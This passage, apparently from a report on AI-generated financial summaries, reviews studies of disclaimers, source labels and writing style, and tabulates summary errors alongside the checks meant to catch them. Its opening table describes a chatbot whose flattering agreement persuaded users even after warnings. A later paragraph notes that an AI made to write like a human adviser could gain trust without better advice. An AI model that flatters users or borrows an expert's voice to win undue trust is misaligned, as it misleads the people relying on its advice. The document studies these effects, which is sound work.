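| AI label only | No detectable change | −0.05 | +0.03 |
| Warning about agreement | −0.11 to −0.18 | −0.08 | +0.06 |
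| Warning about agreement and harm | −0.11 to −0.16 | −0.09 | −0.01 |

None of the values in the last two columns differs reliably from zero. The explicit warnings made people trust the chatbot slightly less, but did not detectably weaken the influence of its advice. A small benefit is still possible, because the margin of error allows for a reduction of up to about 0.2 in the belief that the user was in the right. People may also find it easier to discount a claim about a company than flattery about themselves, so the result is only a rough guide to how well financial warnings would work.

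Labels can still affect how people rate financial advice. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) reports an experiment in which 285 people rated advice that varied only in style, not in its facts, numbers or recommendation. They rated the human-expert style above the AI style on nine of ten measures, by 0.20 to 0.47 in Cohen's *d*. Without source labels, the expert style still led on eight measures, by up to 0.60. Much of the difference therefore came from the writing itself, and a firm that made its AI write like an adviser might gain more trust without improving the advice. The experiment did not measure what people did with their money.

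Where a disclaimer appears may matter less than designers hope, but the evidence is weak. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) found no significant effect of placement among 52 people. Participants rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 out of 5 even when the text had no disclaimer, so self-reports are a poor measure of whether disclaimers work.

A "forward-looking" label would be more specific. On "Halden will file in the second half", it would remind the reader that the filing has not happened yet. But the same label would fit "Halden may file", so it would not tell the reader that the filing might not happen or that the regulator has a role. The label "Depends on talks with the regulator" would take little more space and would give the reader the missing condition.

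The table matches each error with the measures designed to catch it. Few of these measures have been tested on hedged company statements.

| Error | Example | What can catch it | What misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | "Marlow's revenue rose 21%" | A check against tagged figures in the filing | AI labels and general disclaimers |
| Qualification dropped from a sentence | "Halden will file in the second half" | A rule that hedged support is not full support, or the original sentence beside the summary | Number checkers, AI labels and confidence scores |
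| Qualification left elsewhere in the filing | "Marlow's revenue rose 12%" | A caveat-keeping prompt or a source audit, in some cases | Number checkers and a quotation of the headline sentence alone |
| Overcommitment | "True: Halden will file this year" | Separate labels for missing and conflicting evidence, if the model uses them | True-or-false checkers and confidence scores that stay high |
| Silent reading | "Marlow grew 12%", to someone asking about the existing business | A question to the user, or an answer that names its reading | Arithmetic checks |
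| False source | "Marlow has raised its forecast to 30%" | A comparison with the company's official announcements | Checks against the forged text, and quotations from it |
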